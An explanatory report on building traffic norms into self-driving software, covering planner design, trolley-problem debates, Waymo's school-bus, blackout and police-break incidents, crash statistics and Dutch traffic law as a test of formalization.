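# Machine ethics for autonomous vehicles: open research problems in building normative reasoning into self-driving systems

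## What it means for a car to drive by norms

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in line with ethical norms. One of its most practical branches concerns autonomous vehicles (AVs), whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions. Companies already run AVs as taxis in some American cities, where other road users count on a driver to stop at red lights, leave cyclists some room and let merging cars in. They also count on a driver to know when one of these norms should yield to another. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have been trying to build that ability into software for a little over a decade, with partial success.

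A norm is a standard of conduct: it marks what someone ought to do, ought not to do or may do. On the road, norms can be legal, moral or customary. Legal norms come from legislatures and courts. Some are exact, like a speed limit, and some are broad, above all the duty of care, which is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Moral norms hold whether or not a statute backs them. The transport researcher Noah Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), describes a driver who puts herself in slight danger to avoid a jaywalker, a person to whom, he says, she owes no legal duty. (A lawyer might answer that the duty of care covers jaywalkers too, but it probably stops short of asking her to endanger herself.)

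Customary norms grow out of what drivers do. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, mention drivers who flash their headlights to let someone merge, or blink their hazard lights as a thank-you. Custom can contradict the law. Gerdes and Thornton (2015) observe in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driver who keeps to the speed limit in the left lane of an American highway may soon learn that other drivers expect them to go faster. They find a robot that systematically bends traffic law somewhat unsettling, but add that Google had nonetheless programmed its cars to exceed the posted limit on command.

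### From sensors to steering

Most driving systems divide the work into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings, such as a stationary van twelve metres ahead and a cyclist behind doing 20 km/h. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control software converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems replace much of this chain with a single neural network that converts camera images into driving actions.

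Every step in the chain is uncertain. Goodall imagines a car that detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk with 90% confidence, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and estimates a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 63% chance of a person in the road if the car stays in its lane, compared with a 2% chance of a hidden vehicle if it moves over. To determine whether the car should change lanes, someone must also judge how bad each collision would be.

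The car also keeps revising its decisions as it drives. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects AVs to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. Because the true state of the world is never certain, this type of software keeps a probability for each possible state, updates those probabilities with every new observation, and picks the action with the best expected reward over the steps to come. If the software gives an 80% chance that the van ahead has parked and a 20% chance that it is queueing, waiting two more seconds may be worthwhile because the van might move.

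### Where norms enter the software

A designer can write a norm, such as "never cross a solid line", as a hard constraint, so that the planner rejects every trajectory that violates it. Hard constraints are easy to state and check, but when the planner cannot satisfy all of them at once, the car may simply stop, which is often unsafe on a fast road. Giving some norms strict priority over others can also make a crash worse. Goodall gives the example of a car that must avoid hitting other vehicles if there is any way to do so. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a crash, when braking would have made the crash much milder.

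The alternative is to put the norm into the cost function, a formula that scores each trajectory so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton start from the simple task of following a desired path:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2$$

Here $e(i)$ is the distance between the car and the desired path at step $i$, $N$ is the number of steps the software looks ahead, and $C_1$ is a weight. Engineers can add other terms, such as one for jerky steering. They can add a norm the same way, as a penalty for each moment the car spends over the line. A high weight makes crossing rare but still possible. Designers can set priorities among goals this way, though Gerdes and Thornton warn that it works only to an extent once some penalties are orders of magnitude greater than others. If one weight is enormous, the planner reacts to tiny changes in that term and nearly ignores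 the rest.

Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, likens constraints to deontology, which bases morality on duties and rules, and costs to consequentialism, which judges an act by its outcome. Thornton tested different combinations of the two on a test vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

Norms can also be built in as explicit rules. Programmers write each rule as a statement in logic, and the software derives what the car must or may do in a given situation. This approach suits defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them. That is one reason some researchers build rulebooks, which are sets of ranked rules that a planner can use to measure violations. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Fisher, List and colleagues add that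 logic allows formal verification, a mathematical proof that the reasoning works as intended. They also concede that moral rules are often vague, context-dependent and in conflict with one another, and that nobody has fully formalized common-sense morality.

Finally, instead of writing norms, engineers can train a network on recordings of human driving, so that it copies what people did in similar situations. The network then learns unwritten customs, but also bad habits. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varied by region, and drivers tended to discriminate by age, race and income. Fisher and colleagues add that a system trained this way may be unable to explain why its choice was the moral one. Researchers in AI and law similarly distinguish reasoning about norms, regimentation (building the system so that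 it cannot break them) and training as routes to compliance. The approaches can be combined, and a car might well use a trained network to propose trajectories and a set of constraints to filter them.

### A delivery van and a solid line

A van stops in its lane on a two-lane street with a solid centre line, and the driver switches on the hazard lights and carries a parcel into a building. An AV pulls up behind the van. Local law forbids crossing the line, the oncoming lane is empty, and three cars are waiting behind the AV. Most human drivers would wait a little, check the oncoming lane, and go round the van.

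The software first has to determine that the van is parked. Cruise, a former robotaxi company, had its cars check for hazard lights, how long the vehicle had been still and whether it was a type that often double-parks, according to Digital Trends. The software then has to deal with the line. Thornton described a similar case to New Atlas, in which an obstacle fills half a lane beside a double line. If the designers treat the line as a strict constraint, she explained, the car has to come to a complete stop and wait until the obstacle goes away.

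Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 1 point for each second of waiting and 10 points for each second over the line, and passing the van takes four seconds. Passing then adds 40 points, so the planner does it whenever it predicts that the van will stay for more than 40 seconds. A penalty of 10 points a second may be about right on a straight street at noon, but it is far too low just before a blind bend and may be too high when an ambulance is waiting behind. Keeping to one's lane is a conditional value, meaning that its weight or priority depends on the situation. The research problem is to determine which features of a scene should change which weights, and by how much, without writing a separate table for every street.

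Even with the right weights, the AV cannot satisfy everyone. If it crosses the line to pass the van, it breaks a traffic rule. If it waits, it delays its passengers and the cars behind. If it squeezes between the van and the line, it drives close to where the delivery driver will step out. This is a norm trade-off, a choice in which every available action falls short of some norm. Knowing how much each norm weighs on this street does not settle how the planner should combine them, or whether some norms, such as not endangering the delivery driver, should never be traded for saved time.

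If the AV does cross, people will ask whether it had a good reason. A mitigating factor can be a justification, which makes breaking a norm right, or an excuse, which makes it less blameworthy. "The lane was blocked and nobody was coming" is an attempt at justification, because it claims that crossing was right and that any driver in that position could have done the same. If the paint had worn away and the perception software mistook the solid line for a dashed one, that would be an excuse. Crossing was still wrong, but it was less blameworthy because a careful human might have made the same mistake.

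A planner can use justifications in advance, as conditions that override a rule. It cannot use excuses this way, since nobody can sensibly plan to act wrongly and be forgiven. Excuses matter afterwards, to investigators and courts, and some that work for human drivers apply poorly to software. A driver who swerves in panic had only a second to think, whereas a programmer wrote the AV's logic months or years earlier, as Goodall points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). It is unsettled whether a machine can have an excuse at all, or only its makers can.

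In the Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes considers an AV that crosses a double yellow line, with no oncoming traffic, to avoid hitting a cyclist. The AV may have violated the traffic code, but in his view it has not broken the law, because it did what was necessary to avoid a collision and kept its duty of care to other road users. The van is a harder case. Nobody gets hurt if the AV waits, so only the delay could justify breaking the rule, and it is much less obvious how long a delay would be enough.

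A patent awarded to Google shows how far arithmetic can go here. In its example, an AV has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic signal. The truck may be waiting for a green light, or it may have broken down or be making a delivery. Moving into the left lane would give a better view but carries some risk. The inventors multiply how bad each possible event would be by its probability, with figures that Goodall reproduces and describes as merely examples:

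| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle coming up in the left lane hits the AV | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| AV hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| AV loses its camera's present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| AV loses another sensor's present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
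| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the AV is going straight on and 58 if it plans to turn right, so a spoiled turn outweighs all the crash risks together by nearly eight to one. This is defensible because the spoiled turn is certain and the crashes are very unlikely. But the list contains only harms and inconveniences. It has no entry for breaking a rule or cutting in on someone, so a planner that used it would give no weight to the rule against crossing a solid line.

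### Goodall's case for machine ethics in vehicles

The idea of giving machines rules of conduct is older than the field of machine ethics. In Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, a robot gets stuck between an order and a law requiring it to protect itself. The first working programs advised people who had time to think. One of them, Jeremy, scored an act by multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of its effects, which the user had to estimate. Another, MedEthEx, applied the recognised duties of medical ethics and learned from cases that experts had judged. Meanwhile, cars were starting to drive themselves. In 2007, vehicles from three teams finished an urban driving contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, within its time limit. In 2010, Google announced that it had been testing a fleet of seven self-driving cars on public roads.

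Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, brought these two lines of work together. He argues that driving at speed always carries some risk. At 100 km/h, a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight seconds to stop and a passenger car needs three, and no one can reliably predict what every nearby road user will do in that time. The software must decide how much risk to accept and how to divide it between the car's occupants and everyone else, and no human can supervise the choice in time. Dividing risk between people is an ethical matter, so the software makes ethical decisions whether or not anyone designed it to. Goodall then answers nine criticisms, three of which bear most directly on norms.

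Goodall argues that a car needs more than current law to guide its driving. He borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a tree branch lies in the road and a car that obeys the double yellow line to the letter waits until somebody clears it. Legislators could add an exception, but then programmers would need definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" that a computer can apply using uncertain sensor data. Legal theorists call this kind of vagueness "open texture", meaning that it takes judgment to apply a word like "reasonable" to new cases. Goodall grants that a sufficiently complete body of law, written so that computers could interpret it, would solve the problem, but he says current law is nowhere near that.

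Goodall disagrees with another criticism, that it would be unfair to demand ethical decisions of machines because human drivers hardly ever make them. He thinks drivers often make them without noticing, for example when they speed or cross a yellow line to give a cyclist more room. Both are ethical decisions because they shift risk from one person to another.

Goodall calls the last of the three criticisms perhaps the strongest. If AVs will save lives, then any research that delays them will lead to more deaths. He answers that a fall in total deaths might still be unacceptable if, say, more cyclists died, that the public does not fear all risks equally, and that the safety benefit was still speculative. By his figures, a car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver. Fleets have driven much further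 since he wrote in 2014, but his point about who bears the remaining risk does not depend on mileage. The criticism also assumes that work on norms delays deployment, which is doubtful if a car without them would get stuck behind every parked delivery van.

### From trolley problems to everyday driving

For several years, most discussion of AV ethics focused on crashes. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would pull the switch but think it wrong to save the five by pushing a large man in front of the tram. Philosophers compare such cases to find the principles behind these judgments. In the AV version, a car must either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

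*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) turned such cases into an online game. Each session showed 13 unavoidable accidents, and players chose whether the car should swerve or stay on course. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, the victims' age and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for older ones. The strength of these preferences differed between three large clusters of countries. The preference for the young conflicts with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinctions by personal features such as age.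 Awad and colleagues warn policymakers to expect a backlash if they go against the majority's preferences, but do not tell them to follow those preferences.

Researchers turned towards ordinary driving partly because the crash dilemmas fit real cars poorly. Players of the Moral Machine knew for certain who was in the road and who would die, and *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the experimenters acknowledged this limitation. Himmelreich doubts that a car would often face an unavoidable collision and still have enough control to choose its victim, and Davnall (2019) argues from the physics of tyres and braking that the least risky response is always to brake in a straight line. However, Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments that such cases are irrelevant, and Himmelreich himself agrees that rare dilemmas will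 happen sooner or later and that someone must program a response. His better argument does not depend on trolley cases. How one person approaches a crosswalk makes little difference overall, but every car with the same software repeats the same approach at every crosswalk, so a slight change in caution can add up to a sizeable number of injuries and a great deal of lost time. There is still little evidence on what people expect in ordinary driving. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, report that lane changes, merging and intersections have been studied far less than life-and-death dilemmas.

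## Waymo's robotaxis among school buses, police and failed traffic lights

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. It started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. Its cars crash less often than human drivers, but between September 2025 and November 2026 they repeatedly mishandled situations in which the usual rules of the road had changed because a school bus had put out its stop arm, the traffic lights had gone dark, or police were holding traffic back. Regulators looked into several of these cases and Waymo has explained some of them, so the evidence goes beyond the videos that made them famous.

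A car can break a norm because it fails to detect the fact that triggers the norm, such as a flashing light. It can also detect the fact but have no rule about it, or have the rule but give it too little weight against something else, such as delay. These failures need different remedies. More training images of stop arms, for example, will not help a car that detects the arm and drives on. Outsiders mostly see only what the car did, which often fits more than one explanation.

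### Stopped school buses in Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Texas law then requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped, including oncoming drivers if the road has no median. A competent driver needs very little judgment here. She stops, watches for children and waits until the bus driver pulls the arm in, however many cars are queueing behind her. A parked delivery van might justify crossing a solid line, but hardly anything short of an emergency would justify passing the bus, since a child may step out from behind it.

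On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus's arm had retracted, according to the company's chronology in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Media reports prompted NHTSA, the federal agency that oversees vehicle defects, to open an investigation on 17 October covering an estimated 2,000 cars, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

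The most detailed complaints came from Austin ISD, a Texas school district, whose letter to Waymo listed 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were loading and unloading. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, saying its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A recall of this kind consists of a software update and a legal filing. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told The Robot Report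 that holding high standards "means recognizing when our behavior should be better".

Austin's school district said that violations continued after the recall, and its count had reached 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA opened it mainly because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March.

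It is hard to tell from this how much the fix helped. Waymo told NHTSA that it completed the update on 17 November 2025, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The recall covers software that dates from 20 August, so the faulty period lasted about three months, while the period since has lasted nearly a year. Incidents could therefore have become much rarer per week and still fall mostly in the later period. Five of Austin's first 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its updates, but some of the cars involved may not have had the finished version yet. The absence of citations since March is mildly encouraging, though schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it. The total number of incidents is redacted in the public version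 of NHTSA's filing, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one incident step by step in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent, a person who advises cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in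 all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

In this case the software evidently had the norm. It stopped, and it asked the very question on which the law turns. The factual mistake was a human one, but the system's designers had also decided how much that human's answer should count, and this was a matter of weighing. Some invented figures show how it might go wrong. Suppose the car's cameras give a 90% chance that the signals are active, so the odds are 9 to 1, and suppose remote agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. A "No" is then 99 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, which changes the odds to 9 in favour and 99 against:

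$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083$$

After one "No" from a very reliable agent, there is still about an 8% chance that children are boarding. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when that chance is below about 0.1%, so it should ask again or wait for the bus to leave. NTSB has not published the figures the car used, if it used any.

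The causes of the other school bus incidents are less clear. NHTSA describes the defect as passing a bus after initially slowing or stopping, which suggests that the cars usually detected something. They may have stopped detecting the stop arm. They may also have treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle and driven around it once the way looked clear, in which case they lacked the part of the norm that requires staying stopped. The public record does not establish the causes, and the recall query is partly intended to find them.

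The wrong answer from the agent in Michigan is a weak excuse for Waymo, because the agent was part of the company's own operation. Even a human driver who relied on advice from someone who should have known would have a poor excuse, though a better one than Waymo's, because she could see the bus's stop arms for herself. The five human drivers do not help Waymo's case either. They show that passing a school bus is common on that street, which is a reason to compare robotaxis with a competent driver rather than with the other drivers there.

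### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power failure blacked out a large part of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Nearly 1,600 Waymo cars reportedly stopped, some at intersections where they blocked other traffic.

California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, where each driver stops and whoever arrived first goes first. That rule soon stops working in heavy traffic, because drivers queued on all four sides lose track of who arrived first. Human drivers then rely on custom. They alternate between directions, wave each other through, or creep forward to show that they mean to go. A competent driver would have kept moving slowly that evening.

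Waymo explained the failure in a company post a few days later. The company said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and got through more than 7,000 of them that day, but the cars sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm their interpretation of the situation. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars stopped while they waited for a response. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

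Such a backlog builds up quickly. If 40 agents each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 80 a minute. When 20 requests come in during an ordinary minute, every car gets an answer almost at once. If 400 arrive in the same minute, the last car waits about five minutes, as does any traffic stuck behind it. The congestion may then create situations that other cars need help with, which leads to more requests.

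If Waymo's account is right, the cars perceived the situation adequately and knew the norm, but gave the wrong weight to checking with a human. Checking causes little trouble when one car does it and a lot when hundreds do it at once, but the cars seem to have valued it the same in both situations. Himmelreich's point that identical software repeats the same choice at every crosswalk applies here too, because the cars all made the same cautious choice at the same time and then competed for the same few helpers. Whether caution was worthwhile depended on how many other cars were also asking for help, which no single car could see from its intersection. Waymo's remedy fits this diagnosis, since the company said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

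The explanation comes from Waymo alone, and the company said only that the backlog delayed cars "in some cases", so some may have stopped for other reasons, such as traffic that was already jammed. It is unclear how well the cars handle the customary part of the norm. A car can get through a dark intersection at a quiet hour by following the legal rule alone, but a crowded one requires some negotiation, and a car that never creeps forward could wait for a very long time.

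### A police traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were clearing debris from a freeway at the edge of San Francisco. They used a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow traffic and hold it behind them until the road ahead is clear. A driverless Waymo car reached the stopped line and tried to get past. A passenger in another car filmed it.

Press accounts of what happened next differ. According to the headline of Woodard (2026), *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, the car got through, but the article's summary describes only an attempt. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter reports a less dramatic sequence, which the Highway Patrol confirmed. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, officers closed the gap, and the car went back into the line. This version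 fits the footage better and is safer to rely on.

The norm is that drivers stay behind the police until the police let them go. Traffic laws generally rank an officer's directions above signs and signals. The officers create this norm on the spot with flashing lights and the position of their cars, without any sign or painted line, and a driver has to work out from these cues that the empty lanes ahead are closed. Most people would manage this even if they had never heard of a traffic break, because they would see police cars standing across a freeway and everyone else stopped, and infer that there must be a reason.

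Public information doesn't establish why the car failed to do the same, though Waymo could presumably tell from its logs. The car may not have recognised the vehicles as police cars. It may have recognised them but had no representation of a traffic break, so that it registered only slow vehicles with a gap between them and open road beyond, the kind of opening a planner is normally designed to find. Or it may have detected that police were directing traffic and still given too much weight to making progress. The second explanation seems the most natural, because the car behaved much as it would in an ordinary queue, but its hesitation near the gap is compatible with all three.

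The incident contributed to an order by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. The main reason for the order was that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 the day before the traffic break. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that earlier restrictions and fixes after similar incidents in May had not prevented this (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The department found an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

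Construction zones raise the same difficulty as the traffic break. Cones and temporary signs override the lane markings, so the car has to follow a newly posted norm instead of one still visible on the road. Waymo had already recalled its software in 2026 because cars were driving into closed freeway work zones. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, describes the risk as a higher potential for collisions when a car drives through such a zone at speed. The incursions came back after a recall, which suggests that the problem is harder than teaching the car to detect a cone, although the filing does not include what went wrong inside the software.

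Other companies seem to have similar trouble. In a July 2026 letter to AV developers, NHTSA described "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It listed cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

### Crash rates and norm competence

Despite these problems, Waymo has a good crash record. The most careful independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer crashes with no other vehicle involved.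 Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

Companies must report even minor bumps to NHTSA, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% that a person would probably have taken to the police, of which 64 involved Waymo cars driving themselves. That number is small enough for the results to vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only just begun. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the driverless operation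 examined, and the data end before any of the three incidents.

Waymo's more recent figures are even better. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury than human drivers. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the IIHS result for injuries is so close to the second figure that there is little reason to doubt the general picture.

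When the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argued that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. This is sound advice about crash risk, because a video of one car at one traffic break is almost no evidence of how likely a passenger is to get hurt. But crash data don't measure how well a car follows norms, and collecting more of them would not change that.

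The main reason is that most violations end without a crash. NTSB found no collision on East Oltorf Street, and Waymo reported none in the Route 101 closure. At San Francisco's dark intersections, the cars mostly obstructed traffic by standing still. A fleet that stopped at every difficult intersection would have a very low crash rate even though it blocked traffic.

Rare situations also have little effect on an average taken over miles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles and illegally pass one bus in 50. The fleet would make 20 illegal passes per million miles, which a school district would find intolerable. If one pass in 10,000 hits a child, the fleet's crash rate rises from 1.28 to 1.282 per million miles, a difference too small for a study of 50 million miles to detect.

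Finally, other people often prevent the crash. At the traffic break, officers moved their cars to close the gap. In Austin, children and bus drivers are trained to watch for vehicles that fail to stop. An encounter counts as a success in the crash statistics even when someone else made up for the car's mistake.

Crash rates are some evidence of how well a car follows norms. Many human crashes come from breaking simple ones, such as the rules against speeding or driving drunk, and a car that keeps these rules will crash less. IIHS also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. A car that braked unexpectedly would probably get hit from behind more often, so this is modest evidence that Waymo's cars behave predictably in ordinary traffic. It is not much evidence of how they handle norms that are unusual or that people signal by hand,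 which have caused the cars trouble.

To measure those directly, researchers would have to count how many stopped buses, dark signals and police directions the robotaxis met, how many they handled properly, and how human drivers did in the same places. Austin's school buses already carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes illegally, but researchers would also need to know how many robotaxis and human-driven cars came upon a stopped bus and waited.

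### Drivership and the call for explicit rules

In 2025 Waymo researchers introduced the term "Drivership" for good driving that goes beyond avoiding crashes. They connect it with how society expects a driver, human or machine, to behave. These expectations come from law, morality and custom, so Drivership largely overlaps with norms. By this standard, a car that blocks an intersection where the traffic lights have failed has driven badly even if it hits nothing.

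Expecting something of a driver can mean predicting what she will do or holding a view about what she should do. On East Oltorf Street, a parent who had watched four cars pass the bus might well have predicted that the next one would pass too, and would still have demanded that it stop. With a school bus, a good driver has to follow the demand. At a crowded intersection without working lights, she also needs the predictions, because she can take her turn safely only if she does what others think she is about to do. An account of good driving based on expectations therefore needs a way to tell which sense matters in which situation and to rank conflicting demands, and the three incidents are good test cases for it.

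In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) accepts that robotaxis are safer on average but asks what they will do when an officer waves traffic through against the signal, or a construction worker directs cars around an obstruction. He wants NHTSA, which is working on its first federal performance standards for AVs, to make manufacturers list the high-risk conditions in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road layouts or the safety of people outside the car. Manufacturers would then have to demonstrate what the car does in each condition and when its confidence drops. Remote helpers would have defined powers, and whatever they authorise would be logged. The public would get a plain-language "safety contract" explaining how the cars behave around school buses, first responders and blocked lanes.

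Judging by the January incident, the proposal about remote helpers is the most useful of these. It would bar a car from passing a suspected school bus on the basis of a single remote answer. That rule would have kept the car where it was in January, and it would be easy to write and test.

Other parts would have helped less. Tsipursky wants a car to recognise when a situation has gone beyond its normal playbook and then take a safe default action. The car on East Oltorf Street recognised that it was unsure, stopped and asked for help, which is about as good a default as anyone could specify. In San Francisco, the default itself caused the trouble, because stopping is safe for one car on an empty street but blocks traffic when hundreds do it on a crowded one. A list of exceptional situations also covers only those that somebody has thought of, and each entry needs terms such as "legitimate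 authority" that are as open-textured as anything in current traffic law. A published list would still let cities and courts hold a company to its promises, which they can hardly do now.

Waymo has replied publicly by addressing particular faults and citing averages. On the school buses, it pointed to its software fixes and its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. After the freeway ban, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", said that the one on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and promised to work with the DMV. But the DMV will not reopen the freeways to Waymo until the company shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which is fairly close to the demonstrations that Tsipursky asks for.

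California has partly addressed this problem. Under rules adopted in 2026, local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone and send it electronically to AV companies. Cars already inside must leave and others must stay out, according to Sierra Daily News. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that companies have two minutes to redirect their fleets. The car no longer has to infer from smoke and flashing lights that a street is closed, because officials send the closure in a form its software can read. This should work well for a burning building, but it is less suited to a traffic break, where the closed stretch of road moves with the patrol cars and may reopen within minutes.

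## Dutch traffic law as a test of writing road rules in logic

Apart from special cases like California's electronic street closures, traffic law exists only as text written for people. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Henry Prakken, who works on AI and law at the universities of Utrecht and Groningen, uses Dutch traffic law to test how much of such law could be put into software. He concludes that logic can capture the law's structure quite well, including its exceptions and most of its conflicts, but cannot supply the judgment that a few vague terms require.

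### Exact rules and vague terms

Dutch drivers follow the Road Traffic Act 1994, a statute, and the more detailed Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990, which rank below it. Prakken expects them to be easier to formalize than tax or social security law. They are fairly short and seldom change, and most of the rules are concrete because drivers must coordinate within seconds. The rules usually specify what a driver should do in a given situation and list the exceptions as separate permissions. For instance, drivers must keep as far right as possible but need not do so in a motorway traffic jam.

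Some terms still have open texture. Drivers may sound the horn only to avert danger and use the hard shoulder only in an emergency. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop "reasonably". The rule to keep as far right as possible has to mean as far right as is reasonable, since cars that followed it literally would scrape along the kerb. Other terms are clear to any human but hard for a camera system to apply, which is more a problem of perception than of law. For example, drivers may not cut through a funeral procession and must give way to people who have difficulty walking.

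Article 5 of the Act is both the vaguest rule and the most important one. It bans any behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions. It also works as an unwritten exception to every rule in the Regulations, because it takes precedence when following a rule would be dangerous.

Article 5's ban on impeding traffic matters as much for AVs as its ban on causing danger. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety. California law bans driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation. Prakken thinks the car would have violated Article 5 in the Netherlands. Keeping to the speed limit would have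 been no defence, because a speed limit does not permit every lower speed. Google could have replied that its cap was necessary for safety, and the outcome would then depend on what "necessary" means. People could drive safely at 35 mph on that road, but perhaps the prototype could not. The cap became a problem only when cars queued behind, and a fixed number takes no account of that.

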